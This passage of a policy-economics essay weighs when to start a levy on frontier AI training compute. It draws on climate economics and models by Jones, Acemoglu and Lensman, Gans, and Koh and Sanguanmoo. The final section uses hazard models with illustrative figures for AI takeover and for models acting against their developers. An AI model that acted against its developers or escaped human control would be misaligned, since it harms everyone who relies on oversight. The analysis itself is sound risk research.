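The interest rate matters much less over the few years at issue in AI policy than over decades. At a 5 percent interest rate, the price more than quadruples in thirty years but rises only 16 percent in three. In the example with constant costs, discounting at 5 percent changes the cheapest path from three steps of 20 points to steps of 19, 20 and 21. Discounting is therefore a weak reason to postpone a compute levy by a few years.

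### Cheaper cuts later

Falling costs could be that reason, but it depends on why they fall. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, compared two ways climate policy can make emissions cuts cheaper. If the savings come from research and development, society should shift some cuts from the present to the future. If they come from practice, the effect on timing can go either way, because cheaper future cuts favour waiting, but only early cuts make them cheaper. In their numerical simulations, the effect on timing was very weak in both cases.

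Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2024), in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*, reach similar conclusions with a common set of equations. Progress from outside climate policy, such as phone batteries that make car batteries cheaper, favours smaller emissions cuts now and larger ones later. When the emissions budget is fixed, learning by doing also favours later cuts, but less strongly. When progress comes from research, governments should subsidise the research now and make most of the cuts once it has produced results.

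How much to spend at the start depends heavily on which of these assumptions is used. Coppens and colleagues fitted their model to more than 700 published climate scenarios. In the model, it is worth spending $73 more on the last tonne avoided at the outset if cuts get cheaper through practice than if they get cheaper by themselves. Almost all of that gap is a subsidy for using clean technology, so it does not justify a higher carbon tax.

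Goulder's *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy* found that the studies it reviewed differ on the overall timing of carbon cuts, but all recommend starting some immediately. The recommendation to start early with small cuts is therefore fairly robust for carbon.

### Long-lived capital

*When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) shows why spending on emissions cuts need not start low, even if the carbon price starts low and rises. In its model, cutting emissions requires equipment that lasts for decades, such as insulation or clean power stations, and installing it quickly costs more. In the paper's example, retrofitting every building in a country within three months would cost far more than doing it over three decades.

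Let m be the cost of installing the last unit of clean equipment, dm/dt the rate at which that cost changes, w the rate at which equipment wears out and p the carbon price. On the cheapest path,

(i + w) × m − dm/dt = p

The left side is the owner's yearly cost of using the equipment: interest, wear and any fall in resale value. The right side is the carbon payments the equipment saves. Although p keeps rising, the industry eventually has all the clean equipment it needs and has to replace only what wears out, so investment must fall towards the end. Spreading the work out means starting early. The best investment path therefore either falls from the start or rises to a peak and then falls.

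Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared this model with a standard one that has the same costs and carbon budget but allows any level of cuts each year. In the standard model, the best plan is to spend $100 billion in the first year and cut emissions by 12 billion tonnes, about 40 percent of the global total, which they call somewhat unrealistic. In their model, the best plan is to spend $300 billion that year and cut less than 1 billion tonnes. The carbon price is nearly the same in both, so a low starting price is compatible with heavy early spending.

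### A price that starts high and falls

Daniel, Litterman and Wagner also reject the low starting price in *Declining CO2 price paths* (2019). They treat carbon dioxide in the air as an asset with a negative return, and early emissions cuts as insurance against damage of unknown size. The price they find best starts high, may rise briefly, and then falls as uncertainty shrinks and cuts get cheaper.

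They also estimate the cost of delay by forcing cuts to zero for a first period and calculating how much extra consumption people would need in that period to be as well off as without the delay. People would need 11 percent more a year for a five-year delay, 23 percent for ten years and 36 percent for fifteen. Because a longer delay costs more per year and lasts for more years, the total cost rises roughly with the square of the delay's length, from about $1 trillion for one year to about $100 trillion for ten.

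Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen (2020), in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, reply that the carbon price should rise at least as fast as the economy, because climate damage grows with the economy. In their model, the price falls only after 2200, and only if people remove carbon from the air on a vast scale. They attribute part of the high early price in Daniel and colleagues' model to the lack of a separate subsidy for clean energy.

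This dispute is of limited use for AI. In Daniel and colleagues' model, the first decisions come in 2015, 2030 and 2060, so the falling price is a pattern over generations. The dollar cost of delay also depends on climate damage. Both sides want a significant price at the start and disagree mainly about what happens afterwards, whereas the open question for a compute levy is whether to charge anything yet.

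### From carbon to compute

Under a compute levy, abatement is the training compute that laboratories forgo because of the levy. This takes no new equipment, and a laboratory can cancel a training run in a day, far less time than it takes to insulate a country's buildings. Most of the cost is the value of the missing or delayed models, which society bears for as long as the levy holds the frontier back. Restraint on compute is therefore closest to the case in which the industry pays every year for the total cut, where waiting was cheapest.

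Long-lived capital still matters, in the form of the data centres and chip plants that make large training runs possible. Companies commit to these years ahead. Faivre and Cen write that large data centres in Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted power capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A company with such a contract has a strong reason to keep its chips running.

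If a government starts taxing all compute only once the data centres are running, chip owners absorb most of the tax, and a 100 percent rate delays frontier training runs by about one month instead of five. To get the full five-month delay when dangerous models are close, the government has to start the tax years earlier, while companies are still deciding how much to build. This is the best argument for an early start that carries over from climate economics.

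A levy on all compute needs a long lead time, but a levy on frontier runs alone does not, because it raises the price of frontier training almost at once, even when chips are scarce. The start date therefore depends partly on what is taxed.

Carbon and AI also differ in what accumulates. In Coppens and colleagues' model, warming is proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so a tonne does the same harm no matter when people emit it. A training run leaves behind no comparable pollutant. AI development instead builds up a stock of chips, which age, and know-how, most of which lasts. Chips can also keep accumulating under a levy that covers only training.

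A government could still set something like a carbon budget. To prevent dangerous models before a certain date, it could try to limit total progress until then, with each unit of progress counting equally toward the limit whether it came early or late. The Hotelling rule would then give a charge on progress that rises at the interest rate, which is almost flat over three years. But a compute levy charges for FLOP rather than progress, and laboratories can also make progress by using FLOP more efficiently.

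### A levy rewards efficient algorithms

A compute levy differs from a carbon tax because the innovation it encourages can work against its purpose. A carbon tax rewards clean technology, which lowers emissions, but a compute levy rewards algorithms that need less compute, which also reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on data-centre energy and water to encourage more efficient training, and count that as a benefit. More efficient training does help a town short of water, but it undoes part of the effect of a levy meant to delay dangerous models.

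The size of this effect could determine whether an early levy helps. Suppose a 100 percent levy halves the compute in a frontier run and so delays a given ability by about 3 months. If the levy also led researchers to improve algorithms fourfold a year instead of threefold, they would make up for the lost compute in about two years and five months. After that, each new ability would arrive earlier than without the levy. If progress sped up only to 3.3-fold a year, making up for the loss would take about seven years.

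An early levy gives researchers more time to develop algorithms that need less compute, so it carries more of this risk than a levy introduced shortly before dangerous models arrive. Repealing the levy would not remove the problem, because laboratories would keep the better algorithms and get cheap compute back. By contrast, if a carbon tax is repealed, the cleaner technology it encouraged remains a benefit.

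Nobody appears to have measured how much a higher price of compute speeds up algorithmic research. The closest evidence is about limits on the quantity of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 innovations used in pre-training two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine needed negligible compute. Either a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the 36.

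Barnett studied caps, but his data also bear on a levy. The innovations differ so widely in the compute they needed that doubling or halving the cap only slightly changes how many it would allow. A levy that halved the compute for every team's experiments would probably have blocked few of those innovations. This weakens the case that taxing research compute would slow algorithmic progress and so lengthen the delay. But Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing at scale. Compute use has also grown about 2.5-fold a year among new innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, so price may matter more in future. He expects that scarcity could push researchers towards methods that need less compute.

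American export controls on chips provide a rough test of how developers respond to limits on compute. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), hardware limits pushed Chinese developers towards efficient methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites the usual example, DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, against 30.8 million for a Llama model of similar or lower quality that Meta trained on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is right, nobody knows whether DeepSeek would have found the same methods with plenty of chips, and its chief executive called the export bans the company's main problem. A levy also differs from a ban, because a rich laboratory can pay it and keep training as before.

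Laboratories already spend billions of dollars on compute, so they have strong reasons to save it even without a levy. A modest charge would add little to those reasons, so a jump from threefold to fourfold progress looks unlikely at low rates. The risk of such a jump is serious at rates high enough to delay training by many months, which is a reason to reserve a high rate for a short period rather than impose it years in advance.

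### The benefits a delay gives up

The economist Charles Jones weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He asks whether to use the technology and for how long, but his model doesn't include a tax. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper.

Jones assumes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of an average American's life at about six times that person's yearly consumption. A 1 percent risk is then equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. At a 2 percent risk the loss is 12 percent, and society should stop at once.

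As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption. In Jones's model, society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead approaches a ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years in his middle case, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

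The acceptable risk from AI is higher if AI also lengthens lives. In a second version of the model, adopting AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start. If satisfaction from consumption approaches a ceiling, the highest acceptable risk is about 5 percent. It rises to 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate, because gains in survival do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

Jones's numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much harm a delay does. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent, starting a month late leaves consumption about 0.7 percent lower from then on. Dividing by six converts that loss to the equivalent of an extra 0.11 percentage points of extinction risk. If AI would also cut yearly deaths from 1 percent of people to 0.5 percent, a month's delay adds another 0.04 points. A three-month delay would therefore be worthwhile only if it lowered extinction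 risk by nearly half a percentage point. This estimate counts only people who would be alive anyway, and assumes that AI's benefits are near the top of the range people expect. Giving weight to future generations generally means that a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay, though Jones finds that it can raise the acceptable risk if AI also lengthens lives.

Starting early adds a further cost, because the levy also delays weaker models that are useful and not dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of AI progress adds 1 percent to consumption. A levy that keeps the frontier three months behind where it would otherwise be then costs about 0.25 percent of consumption for every year it is in force. Starting it three years before dangerous models arrive costs about 0.75 percent of one year's consumption. If a levy imposed just before those models arrive would raise the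 price of training just as much, starting three years earlier does not delay them any further.

In a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. A cost of 0.25 percent is well below that. But his finding applies to measures that lower risk, so it supports an early levy only if the levy does too.

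Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still reduce the risk, but he leaves this out of his model. Houlden extends Jones's paper by adding the option of a pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best for certain parameter values.

### Temporary taxes for displaced workers

Economists have also studied temporary taxes on new technology for a reason unrelated to catastrophe, which is to help workers whose jobs disappear faster than they can find new ones. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) fits a model to the automation of routine work in the United States, where only about 2.7 percent of affected workers a year moved to other types of job. In the model, the best tax on automation was 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, then gradually declined to about 1 percent by 2020 in the least gradual case. This tax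 starts when the technology begins to displace workers, so it is not a precedent for taxing in advance.

Their results also count against using a levy on training for this purpose. A small tax on using a technology discourages only the buyers who gain almost nothing from it, so society loses little. But slower progress makes the technology worse or more expensive for everyone who would have used it. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slowing either the automation of routine jobs or the growth of competition from Chinese imports, even without any taxes in place. A levy on frontier training works by slowing progress, so a government that wants to protect workers would do better to tax the use of AI where it replaces them.

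## Acting before the danger is known

The cost comparisons so far have mostly treated the danger as known. A government choosing a start date today does not know whether frontier models will ever be able to cause a catastrophe, but it will probably know more in a year. Whether that is a reason to wait depends on which mistakes it could still correct by then.

### Two kinds of regret

Economists first worked out this problem for wild land. Suppose a company wants to mine a valley. The mine is worth 100 if work starts now and 90 if it starts next year. Next year people will also learn whether the untouched valley is worth 180 or nothing, with even odds. The untouched valley is worth 90 on average, so mining now looks better in a simple comparison. But a government that waits can allow the mine if the valley turns out to be worthless and preserve the valley otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth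 135 on average, half of 90 plus half of 180.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some degree. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the extra value "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

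Restraint can also be irreversible. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, argues that the possibility of bad news should shape today's policy when damage is permanent, because a government can relax a strict rule later but cannot repair the damage. If the cost of control is permanent, he argues, the possibility of good news matters more, because good news would make people regret the spending. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the tension between these two kinds of irreversibility. A country may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves useless.

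Neither effect always outweighs the other. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr find no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment is small, but they find a case for immediate cuts when it is large. Pindyck adds that irreversible damage affects today's choice only if people might plausibly want to undo it later.

A compute levy is easier to reverse than an investment in pollution equipment. A legislature can repeal it, and a government that learns after a year that the danger is small has lost only the cost of setting up the levy and about a year of the benefits from slightly better models. A laboratory can delete a dangerous model held only on its own computers, but nobody can recall one after a thief has copied it or the developer has published it. This difference favours acting early, provided that the levy reduces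 the danger and that a government that waited might miss its chance.

### A warning that may come too late

Suppose, using invented numbers, that frontier AI has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and would cause a loss of 1,000 if it were. The expected loss is 100. An early levy that costs 10 and removes a fifth of the loss would save 20 on average, for a net gain of 10.

A government that waits acts only if a warning comes in time. Acting late removes the same fifth of the loss but costs 30, because it is rushed. When the danger is real and the warning is timely, the government saves 200 and pays 30, a gain of 170. If q is the chance of a timely warning when the danger is real, waiting is worth 0.1 × q × 170, or 17q. The early levy is worth 10, so it is better than waiting if q is below about 59 percent.

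Late action costs three times as much as the early levy but is rarely needed, so its average cost is at most 3, compared with 10 for the levy. In this example, that saving is the only reason to wait, and it shrinks as the danger becomes more likely.

| Chance that the danger is real | Net gain from an early levy | Net gain from waiting | Early levy wins if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0 | 8.5q | never wins |
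| 10 percent | 10 | 17q | 59 percent |
| 20 percent | 30 | 34q | 88 percent |
| 30 percent | 50 | 51q | 98 percent |

If the chance of danger is above one in three, the early levy is better than waiting, even if a timely warning is certain. Most of the dispute between people who want to act now and people who want to wait could therefore come from different estimates of the chances of danger and of a timely warning, rather than from different values.

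The example leaves out false alarms. If a harmless technology produces a false warning 10 percent of the time, a government that waits will sometimes pay 30 unnecessarily, which costs it 2.7 on average. The early levy is then the better choice whenever q is below about 75 percent.

It also assumes that late action works as well as early action. A levy on all compute might work less well if imposed late, because chip owners absorb most of it once the data centres exist. If the late levy removed only a tenth of the loss, waiting would be worth 7q, and the early levy would be better at any q.

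A government could also impose a levy early and add another after a warning. If the late levy removed a fifth of whatever loss the early one left, it would be worth another 13q, and the combination would beat waiting at any q. But the effects of the two levies can overlap. Starting a constant levy on frontier runs earlier does not lengthen the delay, so a government that already charges the full rate gains nothing from a second levy unless it raises the rate.

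Finally, the example assumes that the early levy costs the full 10 even if the government learns halfway through that AI is harmless. Suppose instead that in half of the cases where AI is harmless, the government learns this early enough to repeal the levy and save 5. The early levy's net gain then rises from 10 to about 12, and the cut-off rises to 72 percent.

### If knowledge comes with time

The example takes q as given. Economic models of AI regulation differ in their conclusions largely because they assume different sources for the warning.

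Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time, with a chance of λ per year. Every sector then using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Each of these sectors has a probability η of being stuck with the new technology, and the rest can go back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that they harm learning.

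Each year without a disaster makes people more confident. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, Bayes' rule gives

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, so a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average. The probability μ falls to 13 percent after ten years without a disaster, 8 percent after twenty and 3 percent after forty.

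A sector should switch once the yearly gain from the new technology exceeds μ × λ × η times the lasting loss from being stuck with it. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and others follow as μ falls. Adoption should therefore be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the illustration, half of the sectors would be stuck after a disaster, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

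When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its damage grows with its abilities, so it does more harm to sectors that cannot drop it. Most of its value also lies far in the future, so a few years of delay lose relatively little of it. Under the paper's formula, the faster technology starts to spread after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, because the faster one is soon much better than what it replaces. But after 30 years the faster technology is in 14 percent of sectors and the slower one in 29 percent. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though still not all at once.

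The model also implies a path for a tax. Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and the tax that corrects this equals the expected damage to everyone else. It grows each year at the rate

g − λ × (1 − μ)

where g is the technology's growth rate. With the slower technology in the illustration, that is 2.6 − 4.0, so the tax begins at its highest level and at first falls by 1.4 percent a year. If λ were only 2 percent, the tax would rise every year, because damage would grow faster than confidence. In both cases the tax is due from the start, before anyone has seen any harm.

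This supports charging early, but not charging for compute in particular. Acemoglu and Lensman model adoption across sectors, not training. Their tax falls on businesses and institutions that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, and the technology improves at the same rate regardless of the tax. They also assume that growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4 percent in their illustration. At that discount rate, the model would not work with the 10 percent growth that Jones considers.

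Their tax also has to differ between sectors. A single rate delays adoption by every company but doesn't change the order, because the companies with the least to lose still adopt first. The paper gives the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Under any single rate, those companies would adopt early, although society would want them to adopt late. A single rate restores the best outcome only if the sectors that do the most harm to society also suffer the most harm themselves. Otherwise, it can help to ban the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a disaster looks unlikely, and combining a ban with a tax works better than either alone. A tax on training is even less targeted, since a developer pays it before anyone knows what the model will be used for.

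### If knowledge comes from use

Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on people learning at the same speed however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. In the first period of his two-period model, a regulator sets the level of AI use, from 0 to 100 percent. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that percentage.

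Suppose, using invented numbers, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4. The chance of harm is 30 percent, the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, and the regulator can withdraw AI at the end of the first period. Full use in the first period then brings an expected loss of 0.2, but it also shows whether AI is harmful. In the 70 percent of cases where AI is safe, people gain another 1 in the second period, which adds 0.63 to the expected total after discounting. The overall result is an expected gain of 0.43.

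A regulator that bans AI in the first period gains nothing and learns nothing. It still sees a 30 percent chance of harm in the second period, so it bans AI again. An early restriction can therefore become permanent by preventing the experience that would have justified lifting it. Without learning, using AI is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent, and with learning the limit rises to 39 percent. (The manuscript's printed formula for this limit contains a sign error and would give 61 percent.)

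The answer is less clear if people cannot stop using AI once they have started. The table shows the best amount of first-period use with the same benefit and damage. In the last row, if harm exists, the laboratory finds it half of the time.

| How the regulator learns | Reversible, 20 percent chance of harm | Reversible, 26 percent | Irreversible, 20 percent | Irreversible, 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
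| No learning | 100 percent | 0 | 100 percent | 0 |
| From use | 100 percent | 100 percent | 69 percent | 47 percent |
| In the laboratory | 100 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When use can't be reversed, learning about a technology's harms through use makes an optimistic regulator more careful and a pessimistic one bolder. Learning through laboratory tests leads both to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay therefore holds if tests can find the harm and use can't be reversed, but it is much weaker if the harm shows up only in use.

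Some harms appear only in use. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when the thing tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials, and less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. A test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not what happens to a school when every pupil has one. A new social media algorithm can look harmless at first but change behaviour widely after release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments rather than a pause, to find harms while the damage is still limited.

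Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and his argument applies poorly to catastrophes. If the damage is 1,000 instead of 4, using AI without learning is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 0.1 percent. Learning by doing raises that limit to just 0.19 percent, even if people can withdraw AI afterwards. In this two-period model, the chance to learn can never quite double the risk worth taking. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) also finds that liability after the event works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios, depending on how large the harm is relative to the benefits. But a court can't make a company pay for damage many times larger than everything it owns.

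A training levy also blocks less learning about AI's effects than a ban on use does, because schools and companies can keep using existing models while regulators watch what happens. The levy does delay evidence about the next generation of models, by as long as it delays the models themselves.

An early levy at a constant rate gives the government no extra time to respond to a warning, though it does give more time for any work that can begin before one. Suppose the first model to give a clear warning uses a tenth of the training compute of the first model that could cause a catastrophe. At fivefold annual growth, the two are 17 months apart. A 100 percent levy that is already in force delays both models by about 5 months, so the interval stays at 17 months. If the same levy starts just after the warning, it delays only the dangerous model, and the interval grows to 22 months. A rising levy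 that slowed annual growth would also lengthen the interval, to 20 months at fourfold growth or 25 months at threefold growth.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning together, from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time, and makes a recommendation about growth. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up the technology and can never scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, because it gets more than its share of the gains or bears less than its share of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the company has learned or how reckless it is.

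The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given only what it knows. The company may scale up more slowly than that.

The limit works because the company is more reckless than the regulator. The regulator learns little when the company wants to go faster than the limit, since the company might just be willing to risk other people's safety. But a company that chooses to go slower has probably seen something worrying, and a more cautious regulator with the same information would want to slow down too. So the regulator should leave the company free to slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee across everything the company might know and every degree of recklessness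 their model allows.

The regulator might later go back on an announced rule because the company's behaviour had changed its incentives, because some possibilities it once guarded against had been ruled out, or because the technology had already grown past the point where the rule made sense. When the technology can grow only in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and remains worth following at every point.

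This result concerns a cap, and in one respect it counts against a levy. A policy gives the best guarantee only if the company can go right up to the limit without paying a net charge. The regulator has already allowed for the danger in setting the limit, so a charge below it can only discourage growth that the regulator wanted. On this reasoning, a government with a well-chosen cap on run size should not add a levy on the runs beneath it.

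But Koh and Sanguanmoo judge policies by their worst case, whereas Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities, which often favours a tax, uses the average. A government that trusts its estimates of risk has less reason to plan for the worst. The speed limit also needs a regulator that can promptly raise or lower the cap as the evidence changes. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They add that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal.

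### What can be learned below the threshold

A record without disasters is a poor guide to the risks of more capable AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster is evidence of safety because one could have happened that year. But if only AI systems above some capability threshold can cause a catastrophe, weaker systems would leave a clean record whether or not the threshold was close.

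Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a threshold lies between today's largest run and one a hundred times larger, and that it is equally likely to lie in any fivefold stretch of that range. The next fivefold increase then has a 3.5 percent chance of crossing it. If nothing happens, the chance that the range contains a threshold falls from 10 to just under 7 percent, but the following fivefold increase has a 3.6 percent chance of crossing it, slightly more than the first. A regulator could therefore see successive generations turn out safe without gaining any grounds to think the next one safer.

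Tests can give earlier warning than accident records because they can measure partial progress. Suppose a catastrophic task, such as designing a new weapon, has ten steps, and a model has to complete all of them to do any damage. There would be no accident to record until a model completed all ten. Testing each step separately might show that one generation of models can complete four and the next can complete seven, which gives some idea of how much time is left. This works only if testers have identified the right steps and the model performs as well in the test as it would outside.

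The value of testing also depends on when the danger begins. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator decide whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a restricted setting, then use the test results to allow or forbid its release. In the paper's model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome, while a tax equal to the harm falls short because developers and the regulator disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what developers expect.

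If a model is dangerous only once the public can use it, tests between training and release can catch the problem, and there is little reason to tax training. A tax on training is useful mainly against dangers that arise before release, such as someone stealing the finished model or the developer using it for internal research. Testing the finished model may be too late for those dangers, so the warning has to come from smaller models.

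The chance of a timely warning is then the chance that tests on smaller models reveal the danger, multiplied by the chance that the government acts on the result in time. If these were 80 and 70 percent, q in the earlier example would be 56 percent. Waiting would be worth 9.5 and the early levy 10, so the two would be almost equal even with fairly good tests and a fairly quick government.

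## When a month of delay lowers risk most

A month of delay helps more at some times than at others, but the comparison between acting early and waiting assumed that an early levy always removes the same share of the expected loss. Delay gives safety researchers an extra month to prepare for stronger models, but it also exposes the world to existing models for an extra month. Both effects change as AI improves. A constant levy delays the frontier once, by a few months, so its start date determines the stage of AI development at which those months fall.

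### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not already lost it.

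State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world. It builds up every month, because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the laboratory gains, however long that takes. A laboratory that takes twice as long to make the same progress therefore faces twice the state hazard and the same step hazard, so slowing down would increase the total risk if nothing else changed.

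Safety knowledge is what can make delay worthwhile. It consists of methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models, and Gan treats it as a stock, S, that lowers the hazard of every later model. If h is the state hazard per month, k the step hazard per unit of capability and u the pace of progress, then

hazard = (h + k × u) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The monthly hazards sum to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent.

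### What one month is worth

Suppose the laboratory stops building stronger models for a month, continues its safety research, and then follows its original path a month late. Step hazard stops during the pause, but state hazard continues. Call that month's exposure w. Meanwhile safety research adds an amount m to the stock of knowledge, which lowers every later hazard by a fraction of roughly m. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the new knowledge removes about m × A of it. The net value of the month is

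v = m × A − w

Longer pauses have diminishing returns, because each additional month of new knowledge has less hazard left to reduce. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause is worth about 7.5 times the value this formula gives for one month.

The numbers in the scenario come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example begins at Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this progression takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. Strict risk limits on each company would lower the chance to about 40 percent. These figures are the group's illustrative judgments, and nobody has estimated them from data.

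Gan interprets the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and works backwards to find that each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard (m = 0.086). At the start, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent.

Applying Gan's formulas to later dates gives the following values.

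| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Gain from learning (m × A) | Exposure while waiting (w) | Net value (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a month of delay falls by only a quarter over the first year, then drops sharply and becomes negative at month 15.9. Models help to build their successors, so capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By then the current model is too dangerous to keep running while researchers learn, and there is little danger left that new knowledge could reduce.

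The month when pausing stops helping depends only slightly on how the laboratory uses its idle research compute. If the laboratory moves that compute into safety research, it learns about twice as fast. A month's pause at the start is then worth 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If all compute serves customers instead, pausing helps until month 14.8.

When Gan fitted the 40 percent figure, he assumed that an early pause works, so the model is not evidence for it. It shows how the value of a month's delay changes over time, and that pattern depends less on the headline risk. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, and a pause cut the hazard by the same proportion, a month of delay at the start would save about 0.024. The turning point would stay at month 15.9, because the hazard ahead and the exposure would shrink together.

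The weakest input is m, the amount by which a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, because nobody has measured it. If m is zero, v equals −w, and a pause of this kind adds risk at any date.

### The best start for a year-long pause

Gan's base case assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that nothing learned early goes out of date. Both assumptions favour early delay, so Gan also tests a case in which research becomes three times as productive by the end of the path, and another in which half of early knowledge loses its value as models change. The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its compute from capability research to safety research.

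| Safety research by the end of the path | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times as productive | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Equally productive | Half | Month 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

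Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes apply, and even then it is just 3 percentage points better than pausing at once. Month 9.2 is also still early in terms of capability, the measure that matters for danger, which has covered less than a fifth of the path by then.

The case for waiting is somewhat stronger if the whole path takes 36 months at full speed. If half of early knowledge loses its value and research becomes more productive, the best time to start the pause is month 26.1, and pausing at once is about 6 points worse. If only the loss of knowledge applies, the best start is month 21.3, but waiting until then gains only about 1 point.

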